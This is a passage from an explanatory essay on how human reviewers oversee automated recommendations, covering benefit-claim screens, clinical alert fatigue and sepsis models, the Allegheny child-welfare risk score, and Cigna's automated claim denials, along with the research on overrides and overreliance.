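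The most useful addition to what the reviewer sees is probably a fact the system did not have. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on people supervising a chatbot, which had more encouraging results, and concluded that those results probably came partly from people having information the chatbot lacked. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. It may last longer in an office, since even a better model would lack what an applicant could tell the reviewer by phone. But more research by the reviewer does not always prevent mistakes. In another of their experiments, participants searched online to check the chatbot's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

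### Making agreement take some effort

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested several versions with 199 people, such as making them decide before seeing the recommendation or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more. A milder technique is to give only part of the explanation and let the person work out the rest. When de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this on route-finding and correcting text, it also reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but how well people did depended on the person and the difficulty of the task.

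Requiring a written reason only for overrides probably discourages them, as Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests. An office could remove the imbalance by requiring a reason for agreement too. None of these experiments tested that, and reviewers could paste the same sentence into every file. "Which document supports this decision?" is harder to answer mechanically than "Why do you agree?"

The best recent test of a lighter approach comes from the team behind the Pakistani trial of physicians using ChatGPT. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. One group also received a nudge, a prompt that influences a choice without restricting it. These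 physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused among physicians in the team's earlier trial, although the comparison is rough because the trials differed. The gain is promising, but the interval is wide, and because the trial tested both parts of the nudge together, it is unclear which one worked.

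The traffic light also gave physicians the verdict of three other models, so it did more than encourage them to think. Those models had a good chance of detecting errors that a researcher had inserted into ChatGPT's advice. They might miss an error ChatGPT made itself if they had learned the same mistake, and the physician would then see a green light. An office that copies the idea should first test how often its second system fails on the same cases as the first.

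### Telling the reviewer what the job is

The instructions help explain why most people in Faas and colleagues' workshops tried to check every answer by grading it themselves. The organisers told them that university rules required a person to check whether the system had awarded valid marks, and gave them a sample solution, the students' answers and the AI's marks. All twelve participants had graded before. One said they knew they were supposed to oversee the AI, but fell back into old habits because of the format of the answers.

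These participants were conscientious and did roughly what the instruction asked. "Check whether the marks are right" describes grading, and they had a grader's materials. An instruction for oversight should name the errors that matter, the cases to open, what to do about a mistake, and when the job is finished. One example is "Look at students who failed by one or two marks, and check whether the AI missed a correct point." One participant who set out to protect students from failing because of an AI error had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another looked for marks to take away and felt bad about it.

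Two of the four groups left out any button to accept or reject an individual test when they sketched their own interfaces, and included only a button to finish the whole task. One resulting design suggestion is to offer a "change grading" button without an "accept" button, so that people don't feel they have to regrade everything. This suits a person on the loop who checks selected cases. It would be wrong for a benefits office that claims a person decides every case, because a file that nobody opened would pass as approved. The caseworker has to work through the evidence herself, and the office has to give her time to do it.

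### One benefit claim on two screens

An invented case shows how these choices fit together. A woman who works part-time receives €420 a month in housing benefit, provided she earns no more than €1,500 a month. Her employer pays her €900 every four weeks. This year she is paid on 1 May and 29 May, so the system counts €1,800 for May and proposes to stop her benefit. Under the office's rules, wages count towards the period in which she earned them, so she is still entitled to the benefit. She has uploaded her payslips, but the system doesn't read uploaded documents.

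| Part of the screen | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Check that the decision is correct" | "Did she earn over €1,500 for a month's work? If unsure, keep paying and ask her" |
| What appears first | "Stop payment: 94% confidence", in red | Payment dates, payslips and her messages |
| Caseworker's own answer | Not requested | Entered before the recommendation appears |
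| Explanation | "Earnings above limit" | "€900 on 1 May + €900 on 29 May = €1,800" |
| Known weakness | In the manual | "Counts wages by payment date; check people paid every four weeks" |
| Agreeing | One click | One line naming the evidence |
| Disagreeing | A code and a written justification | One line naming the evidence |

With the poor version, the caseworker looks up the total, sees that €1,800 is more than €1,500, and confirms the stop within half a minute. With the better version, she opens the payslips first, sees that each covers four weeks, and enters "continue". When the recommendation appears, she sees that she and the system disagree about a single payment, and she can read why in the note. She can then find out which total is right instead of having to decide how far to trust a 94% confidence figure.

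The better version might take six minutes per case. For 80 proposed stops a day, that is eight hours of work instead of forty minutes, which the office may accept for stopping a payment but not for slightly increasing one. Caseworkers will sometimes misread a payslip and continue a payment that should have stopped, so the office still has to compare the hit rate with the false override rate. If the woman had not uploaded her payslips, the caseworker might have only the payment dates and the warning. The caseworker would then need a way to keep the €420 going while asking her for the payslips.

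## Setting when a clinical system interrupts the clinician

In hospitals, the clinician often decides first and the software then checks the decision. For example, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and a warning appears because the patient's record lists an allergy to it. Hospitals call such software clinical decision support. Much of it applies fixed rules about allergies, doses and drug interactions, while some uses a statistical model to estimate whether a patient is deteriorating. The doctor can usually accept or override the warning, and an override may open a short list of reason codes, such as "will monitor" or "patient tolerated before".

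Since the clinician has already formed a view, anchoring is less of a worry here than for a caseworker who sees the recommendation first. But every warning interrupts the clinician's work, and if most warnings are irrelevant or wrong, clinicians may pay less attention to all of them, which is called alert fatigue. The designer therefore has to choose which warnings are important enough to interrupt the clinician.

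### A reasonable model with mostly false alerts

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have a dangerous condition. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it raises an alert for 80% of the patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it raises no alert for 90% of those who don't.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
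| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, so a doctor who looks into each one properly will dismiss about 86% of them. Most alerts are false because 49 patients are free of the condition for every one who has it, the same kind of imbalance as in the bank's loan decisions.

A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of carelessness and no evidence of care, because a careful doctor and a careless one can have the same rate, just as the two clerks refused the same 996 loans. A doctor who dismissed 98 alerts at random would also override 86%, but she would dismiss about 14 of the true alerts and treat only two sick patients.

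The hospital can cut false alerts by requiring a higher score before an alert appears. Suppose this lowers the sensitivity to 60% and raises the specificity to 98%. The model now produces 12 true alerts and about 20 false ones, but it misses eight patients instead of four. Whether that is worse depends on how often doctors act on the true alerts. If they act on 60% of them when there are 114 alerts in total, and on 90% when there are only 32, about eleven patients are treated under the stricter setting instead of ten.

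### What researchers found when they read the charts

Clinicians have overridden most drug alerts for decades. A 2006 review of 17 papers found that they overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, and noted that many overrides may have been justified. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of drug interaction alerts, and that override rates elsewhere had stayed high for 20 years.

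Judging whether an override was justified requires reading the patient's chart. Reviewers who did this for 600 overrides in outpatient care found 53% of them appropriate, and the figure was about 60% at a 793-bed teaching hospital. The rate varies widely by type of alert. At the teaching hospital, 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, compared with only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

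The pattern can change with the software. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own carefully tuned system with a commercial one, which added alerts of little clinical significance about potassium and other electrolytes. The total number of alerts rose about fivefold. In the hospital's intensive care units, clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts under the new system, and two pharmacists judged 81.6% of a selected group of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Overrides of kidney alerts were also mostly appropriate.

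Possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 per 100 of the overrides that the pharmacists judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 per 100 of the appropriate ones. Most of these injuries could have had another cause, since intensive care patients are very ill, but the difference suggests that the inappropriate overrides mattered and that a hospital can learn something from a sample of charts that it can't learn from its override rate.

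### Tired of alerts, or right to ignore them

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians may receive more information than they can sort through, or they may get used to an alert and stop noticing it. The study used data from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who each typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

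Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a year made no difference, and six newly introduced reminders did not become less effective over time. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room to detect any further decline.

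These results favour the first explanation, though they don't show that the clinicians were tired. A doctor who has already considered a warning about a patient may be right to dismiss it when it appears again. Yearly visit counts are also weak evidence about whether doctors read alerts less carefully when they are running late. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find habituation, as the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

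In more recent interviews, hospital staff described badly timed alerts. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) would open a chart for a specific purpose and get a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not the priority at that moment. Another reported no alert fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them, which a hospital would wrongly count as a good result if it only asked staff how tired they were of alerts.

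Acceptance rates can also mislead. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, often because they wanted to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first. When they accepted the preselected order, they signed it only about a third of the time. A dashboard that counts clicks on "accept" would therefore greatly overstate how many patients got the drug.

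There is reasonably good evidence that alerts improve what doctors prescribe, but little evidence so far that they improve patients' health. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials reported an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, but most of those other studies did not account for seasonal changes. Only eleven studies measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit.

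### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of health records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers had evaluated it adequately.

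*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that the model would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the alert setting tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

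Even a true alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 183 of these were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The alert could therefore have made up for a delay in about one flagged stay in 38.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded scores generated after the clinician had intervened.

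Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning would be especially useful in these hospitals.

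Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For comparison, they set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

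| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The new version of the sepsis model outperformed the old one at every site, but a low rate of sepsis still reduces the share of alerts that are correct. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. Alert thresholds also differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's.

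The table understates the work because it counts each patient once, while the model keeps producing new scores. For every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but does not make the alerts more accurate.

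The figures may also overstate the model's performance. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert can prompt. They also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives, so a hospital that adopts it still has to find that out. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

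### Repairing the alerts

Hospitals sometimes respond to alert fatigue by abandoning alerts altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts, and some projects switched alarms off or avoided them because nurses had been unable to cope with them before. Planned changes to an alert system can instead preserve the useful alerts.

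The hospital should first count alerts per clinician and per type, then have two people independently judge a sample of overrides for each alert type. In the hypothetical hospital below, 400 prescribers receive 20,000 drug alerts a month, an average of 50 each, and override 91% of them.

| Alert | Alerts a month | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | 9,000 | 97% | 98% |
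| Recorded allergy | 6,000 | 90% | 92% |
| Drug interaction | 4,000 | 88% | 70% |
| Dose too high for the kidneys | 1,000 | 60% | 10% |

Prescribers wrongly override the kidney alert 540 times a month, which is about a quarter of all inappropriate overrides, even though it makes up only 5% of alerts. The duplicate alert fires nine times as often but produces only about 175 inappropriate overrides. A manager who looked only at the override rate would leave the kidney alert until last. A sample of 100 overrides per alert type is enough to see such differences, since a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

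Reason codes can help reviewers choose which charts to read, but reviewers still need to read them. At Brigham and Women's, clinicians usually gave no reason for overriding an interaction alert, and when they did, the most common was "will monitor". A more specific code is more reliable for some types of alert than for others. When clinicians at one institution chose "inaccurate warning", reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 overrides of allergy alerts but none of 15 overrides of interaction alerts.

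Many bad alerts have a fixable fault. At Brigham and Women's, a warning about two blood thinners appeared when a doctor replaced one with the other, because the software still treated the old order as active. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had already completed one. False allergy alerts are often fixable too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records showing that the patient has tolerated the drug to find them.

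The hospital can then remove the alerts that have no value and sort the rest into tiers. A passive message appears without requiring a response. A soft stop interrupts the clinician, who can continue after acknowledging it. A hard stop blocks the order, or allows it only after a substantial step such as consulting a pharmacist. In the invented hospital, severe interactions might keep a soft stop while minor ones become passive messages. Before removing the duplicate alert, the hospital should review the 270 orders a month that prescribers change because of it.

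The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out a stepped-wedge trial, in which units switch to the new arrangement at different times, in random order. Doctors saw only warnings about interactions that were highly relevant in intensive care. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, which summarises the results for 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations given fell by 12% to 14%, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Fewer alerts went together with safer prescribing, at least where specialists had chosen which ones to keep.

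Evidence for other methods is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have found it feasible to sort alerts into tiers, require a reason for overriding severe alerts, and use software that learns which alerts to suppress. If that software learns from each prescriber's past responses, it could hide the kidney alert in the invented hospital from the doctors who wrongly ignore it.

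### When the software refuses an order

Hard stops are tempting because they work. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes a trial at two Philadelphia medical centres in 2006 and 2007 that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a nearly hard stop or to standard practice. The alert concerned combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect. Clinicians in the first group had to call the pharmacy to continue. They did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group.

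The trial ended early because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine states that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Brian Strom, one of the researchers, as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

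Across 194 alerts, the hard stop prevented roughly 85 more orders than the standard practice would have, or about 21 for every delayed patient. If a delay is as harmful as a serious bleed, the stop is worth having only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have caused such a bleed. The trial did not measure how many would have, and other delays may have gone unnoticed.

Hard stops are best kept for grave errors with almost no legitimate exceptions, such as a dose ten times the maximum. They are harder to justify for interacting drugs, because some patients need both. If a hospital uses a hard stop anyway, the clinician needs a way to get past it within minutes, even at night when the pharmacy has one person on duty.

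The hospital also has to watch for harm after each change. Researchers found the delays in Philadelphia because they were looking for them. Measuring only how often doctors dropped the order would have made the stop look like a clear success. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends monitoring how many alerts people receive, whether they can act on them, how quickly they respond, why they override them, and what happens to patients afterwards. For a hard stop, the hospital should also measure how long each patient whose order was blocked waits for treatment. It should recount alerts whenever it changes its records software, since the fivefold increase at Brigham and Women's followed such a change.

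## Giving caseworkers room to override a risk score

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, work under a less strict rule than a hospital's hard stop. Software gives each reported family a risk score, and if the score is very high, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. The county has used the system since August 2016 and has let outside researchers study it closely. Their findings about human reviewers are more encouraging than those of most laboratory experiments, though some are weaker evidence than they seem.

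### From the phone call to the decision

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely it is that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Suppose a school nurse calls the county's hotline because an eight-year-old boy has come to school hungry three days in a row. A call screener takes down her account, finds out who lives with the boy, and links each person to the county's records. The tool turns hundreds of items in these records, such as earlier reports to the hotline, into a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. (If the nurse had reported sexual abuse, the county would have had to investigate whatever the score.)

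The family scores 19, mostly because of reports about the mother's drug use six years ago. But the nurse also said that the mother is in hospital this week, and that an aunt moved in yesterday and sent lunch today. None of this is in the records, so the score doesn't reflect it. A supervisor who hears this might reasonably close the report.

In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could override this. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes later rules. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the default is not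 to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

The county still seems to use the tool in 2026, since the undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from Allegheny County DHS, describes it in the present tense. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were using similar tools in April 2024. Oregon stopped using one in 2022.

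### A fault that produced wrong scores

In the tool's early days, a fault in the database queries sometimes returned a zero where a family did have a history, so staff saw a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used these errors, which researchers could not ethically have introduced themselves, to test whether staff followed the scores blindly. Using data on 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, they recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

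Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that deserved the mandatory label. They also caught many of the scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

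Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The approval rule may explain part of the difference, because a screener needed special permission to drop a high-scoring report but not to pursue a low-scoring one. Staff may also have preferred to err on the side of investigating.

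The study has two weaknesses as evidence for human judgment. Staff could open the records used to correct the score, so the study shows that they noticed missing data, not that they could outperform a tool that worked properly. The recalculation also used some information that had changed since the call, such as the identity of the suspected perpetrator. If investigations added such information, they could have raised the "correct" scores of the families that staff had chosen to visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes probably mattered less than the fault.

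### What the staff knew that the tool did not

These reviewers were in a much better position than a loan officer who sees only the bank's screen. They had the caller's account, which the tool lacked, and could read the original records behind the score. Many had screened calls for years without a score, so they knew how to interpret those records. The scores also came without explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that listing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.

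Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Staff used the details of each allegation to judge what was probably happening in the family, and relied on the score or overruled it accordingly. They also knew that the tool predicted something different from what they had to decide. In the invented case, the tool estimates whether a judge will order the boy's removal within two years, while the supervisor has to decide whether somebody should visit him now.

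However, staff did not find it easy to disagree with the score. They didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different entries to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work an override required. The two supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues watched made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes, which is enough time to read a report and perhaps make one call.

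Caseworkers who are free to disagree with a risk score can also get into the habit of dismissing it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and noticed very high or low ones, but were unlikely to change their decisions to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and took no account of context. This is a fair criticism of such tools, but a caseworker who is wrong can make it just as easily.

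### Whether discretion narrows racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what Allegheny County's staff decided with what the tool would have decided alone. They reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 under the tool's. After the county supplied corrected data, the same team published new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

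| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The county has never let the tool decide alone. The researchers assumed that, if it did, every family with a score of 15 or more would be investigated, which would have meant more investigations of both Black and white children. The extra investigations inflate the gap between the two groups but don't account for all of it. Under the tool alone, Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to face an investigation, compared with 16% under the staff's decisions. But the staff's gap was almost the same before they had the tool, so it would be more accurate to say that they stopped the tool from widening the gap than that they narrowed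 it.

Allegheny County DHS cites more favourable research by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's designers. Using reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison, they estimated that it cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. But discretion can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Laboratory evidence on whether officials follow advice selectively is mixed, so an office has to check its own overrides by group.

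Whether a smaller gap is a better result also depends on whether the additional investigations would have protected children. The Allegheny data are not enough to tell. In the original analysis, the tool alone was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which is more accurate.

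Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether an override was correct. Like the bank with its refused applicants, the county seldom learns what happened to the families it left alone, so if the boy is still neglected but nobody calls again, the override will look correct. An investigation can also affect the outcome, because the family may get help that keeps the child at home or the investigator may find a reason to remove him.

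### A trial that followed children into hospital

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, partly avoided this problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. In a Colorado county, about five workers at a time meet each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children so that, for roughly half of them, the team could see a risk score from 1 to 20 after reading the allegation aloud. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

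Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. This is about a tenth of the difference between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and those it did not. The overall share of families investigated did not change.

Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, since investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes slightly more often, and the benefits came mostly in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together the family's history, so they could focus on what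 was new in the allegation.

The health results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The fall in injury admissions narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). The index passes it (*p* = 0.046), but the researchers had chosen only its six components in advance, not how to combine them. There was no clear effect on repeat reports or removals. The evidence on race is weaker still, because the trial included only about 170 Black children.

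The trial also randomised access to the score, not the freedom to override it. To estimate the results of using the tool alone, Grimon and Mills assumed that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. Teams with access to the score did somewhat better than this estimate, even under assumptions that favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A mandatory threshold that forced teams to investigate every child with the top score of 20 would have helped much less once the teams could see the scores. Among children with that score whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when it could.

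### Systems whose results officials rarely changed

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered a person's details and answers to interview questions, and could change the resulting profile. According to a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time, worried about how their superiors would react, and tended to see the computer's result as objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

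Spain's VioGén system, in use since 2007, estimates the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the computed level in about 95% of cases. A revised version, VioGén 2, replaced the original in 2025.

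| System | Who can change the result | Permitted direction | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, mandatory label | Supervisor | Down | 34% |
| Polish profiling | Job centre clerk | Any profile | 0.58% |
| VioGén | Police officer | Up only | About 5% |

The shares are not directly comparable, because Allegheny's covers only reports with very high scores, and nobody knows how many results in each system deserved changing. The clerks and officers also supplied the answers the computer used, so they had less reason to disagree with its result than a screener who had heard something that was not in the tool's data. Someone who disagrees can sometimes change an answer instead of the result, so no override is counted.

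Even so, the working conditions would have discouraged overrides. Reconsidering a profile takes time that a clerk with a queue doesn't have. Fear of blame probably matters too. An officer who accepts a low risk level can blame the system if the woman is later attacked, while an officer who raises it has to defend the extra protection as a personal decision. In Allegheny, requiring a supervisor's approval makes overrides harder, but it also means that the screener shares responsibility for them.

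### Who may override, and in which direction

An upward-only rule makes sense where a missed danger is far worse than unnecessary protection. But it causes problems when resources are limited, as they seem to be in Allegheny, where the share of reports investigated stayed the same after the tool arrived. If an office can make 36 visits a day, the tool recommends 36 and staff add four, then four families have to wait unless staff can also cancel visits that the callers' accounts show are unnecessary.

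A reasonable compromise is to let screeners send a low-scoring report for investigation without approval, but require a supervisor's agreement before anyone closes a high-scoring one. Allegheny's low-risk default deserves particular care, because staff were good at catching underestimated scores when there was no such default. Supervisors also need more than the score and a summary. In Allegheny, they can send a report back and have the screener call the person who made it again.

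To justify an override, the screener should state the fact that the score leaves out and how she knows it, for example "Mother in hospital until Friday; aunt confirmed by phone that she is staying". A reason like "professional judgment" would fit any override and gives a supervisor nothing to check. The screener should also write down a recommendation before she runs the tool. Cheng and colleagues describe Allegheny's staff as working in this order, but Kawakami and colleagues describe them as using the score to make the recommendation.

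Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators also applies to screeners hired since 2016, who have never done the job without a score. In 2024 the county was planning to train new staff and give feedback on overrides that had improved or worsened decisions. Keeping the score from investigators helps with that feedback, because their findings in the home are then a fairly independent check on both the tool and the screener. For families that nobody visits, the county would need another source of feedback, such as the hospital records used in Colorado.

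## Telling real review of denied claims from rubber-stamping

A doctor who reviews claims for a health insurer can disagree with the computer, just as a supervisor in Allegheny County can. The patient's medical record often contains facts the computer lacks, but they help only if the doctor opens the record. Some insurers have reportedly arranged the work so that their doctors didn't have to, and some benefits offices left the people affected to find the computer's mistakes.

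### One blood test, from flag to refund

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The news organisation ProPublica traced the claim in a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum.

The system that blocked the claim, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each test with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that are not on Cigna's list. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, signed the denial. Former employees said medical directors did not see patient records in this system. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although it would have been hard to document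 one without a test. He then asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

A doctor should examine such a claim before signing the denial, because every medical denial has to pass through that signature. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so an examination that waits for an appeal would miss the other 95%. Claims that the algorithm approves need less attention, since the insurer bears the cost of a wrong payment. (The second doctor's answer is a reminder that someone can look at the records and still decide badly.)

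Examining claims costs money. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test, which it expected would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost more than it saved. An insurer in that position can pay the claims, as Cigna had been doing, but Cigna added the test to the list.

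### Seconds per case at Cigna

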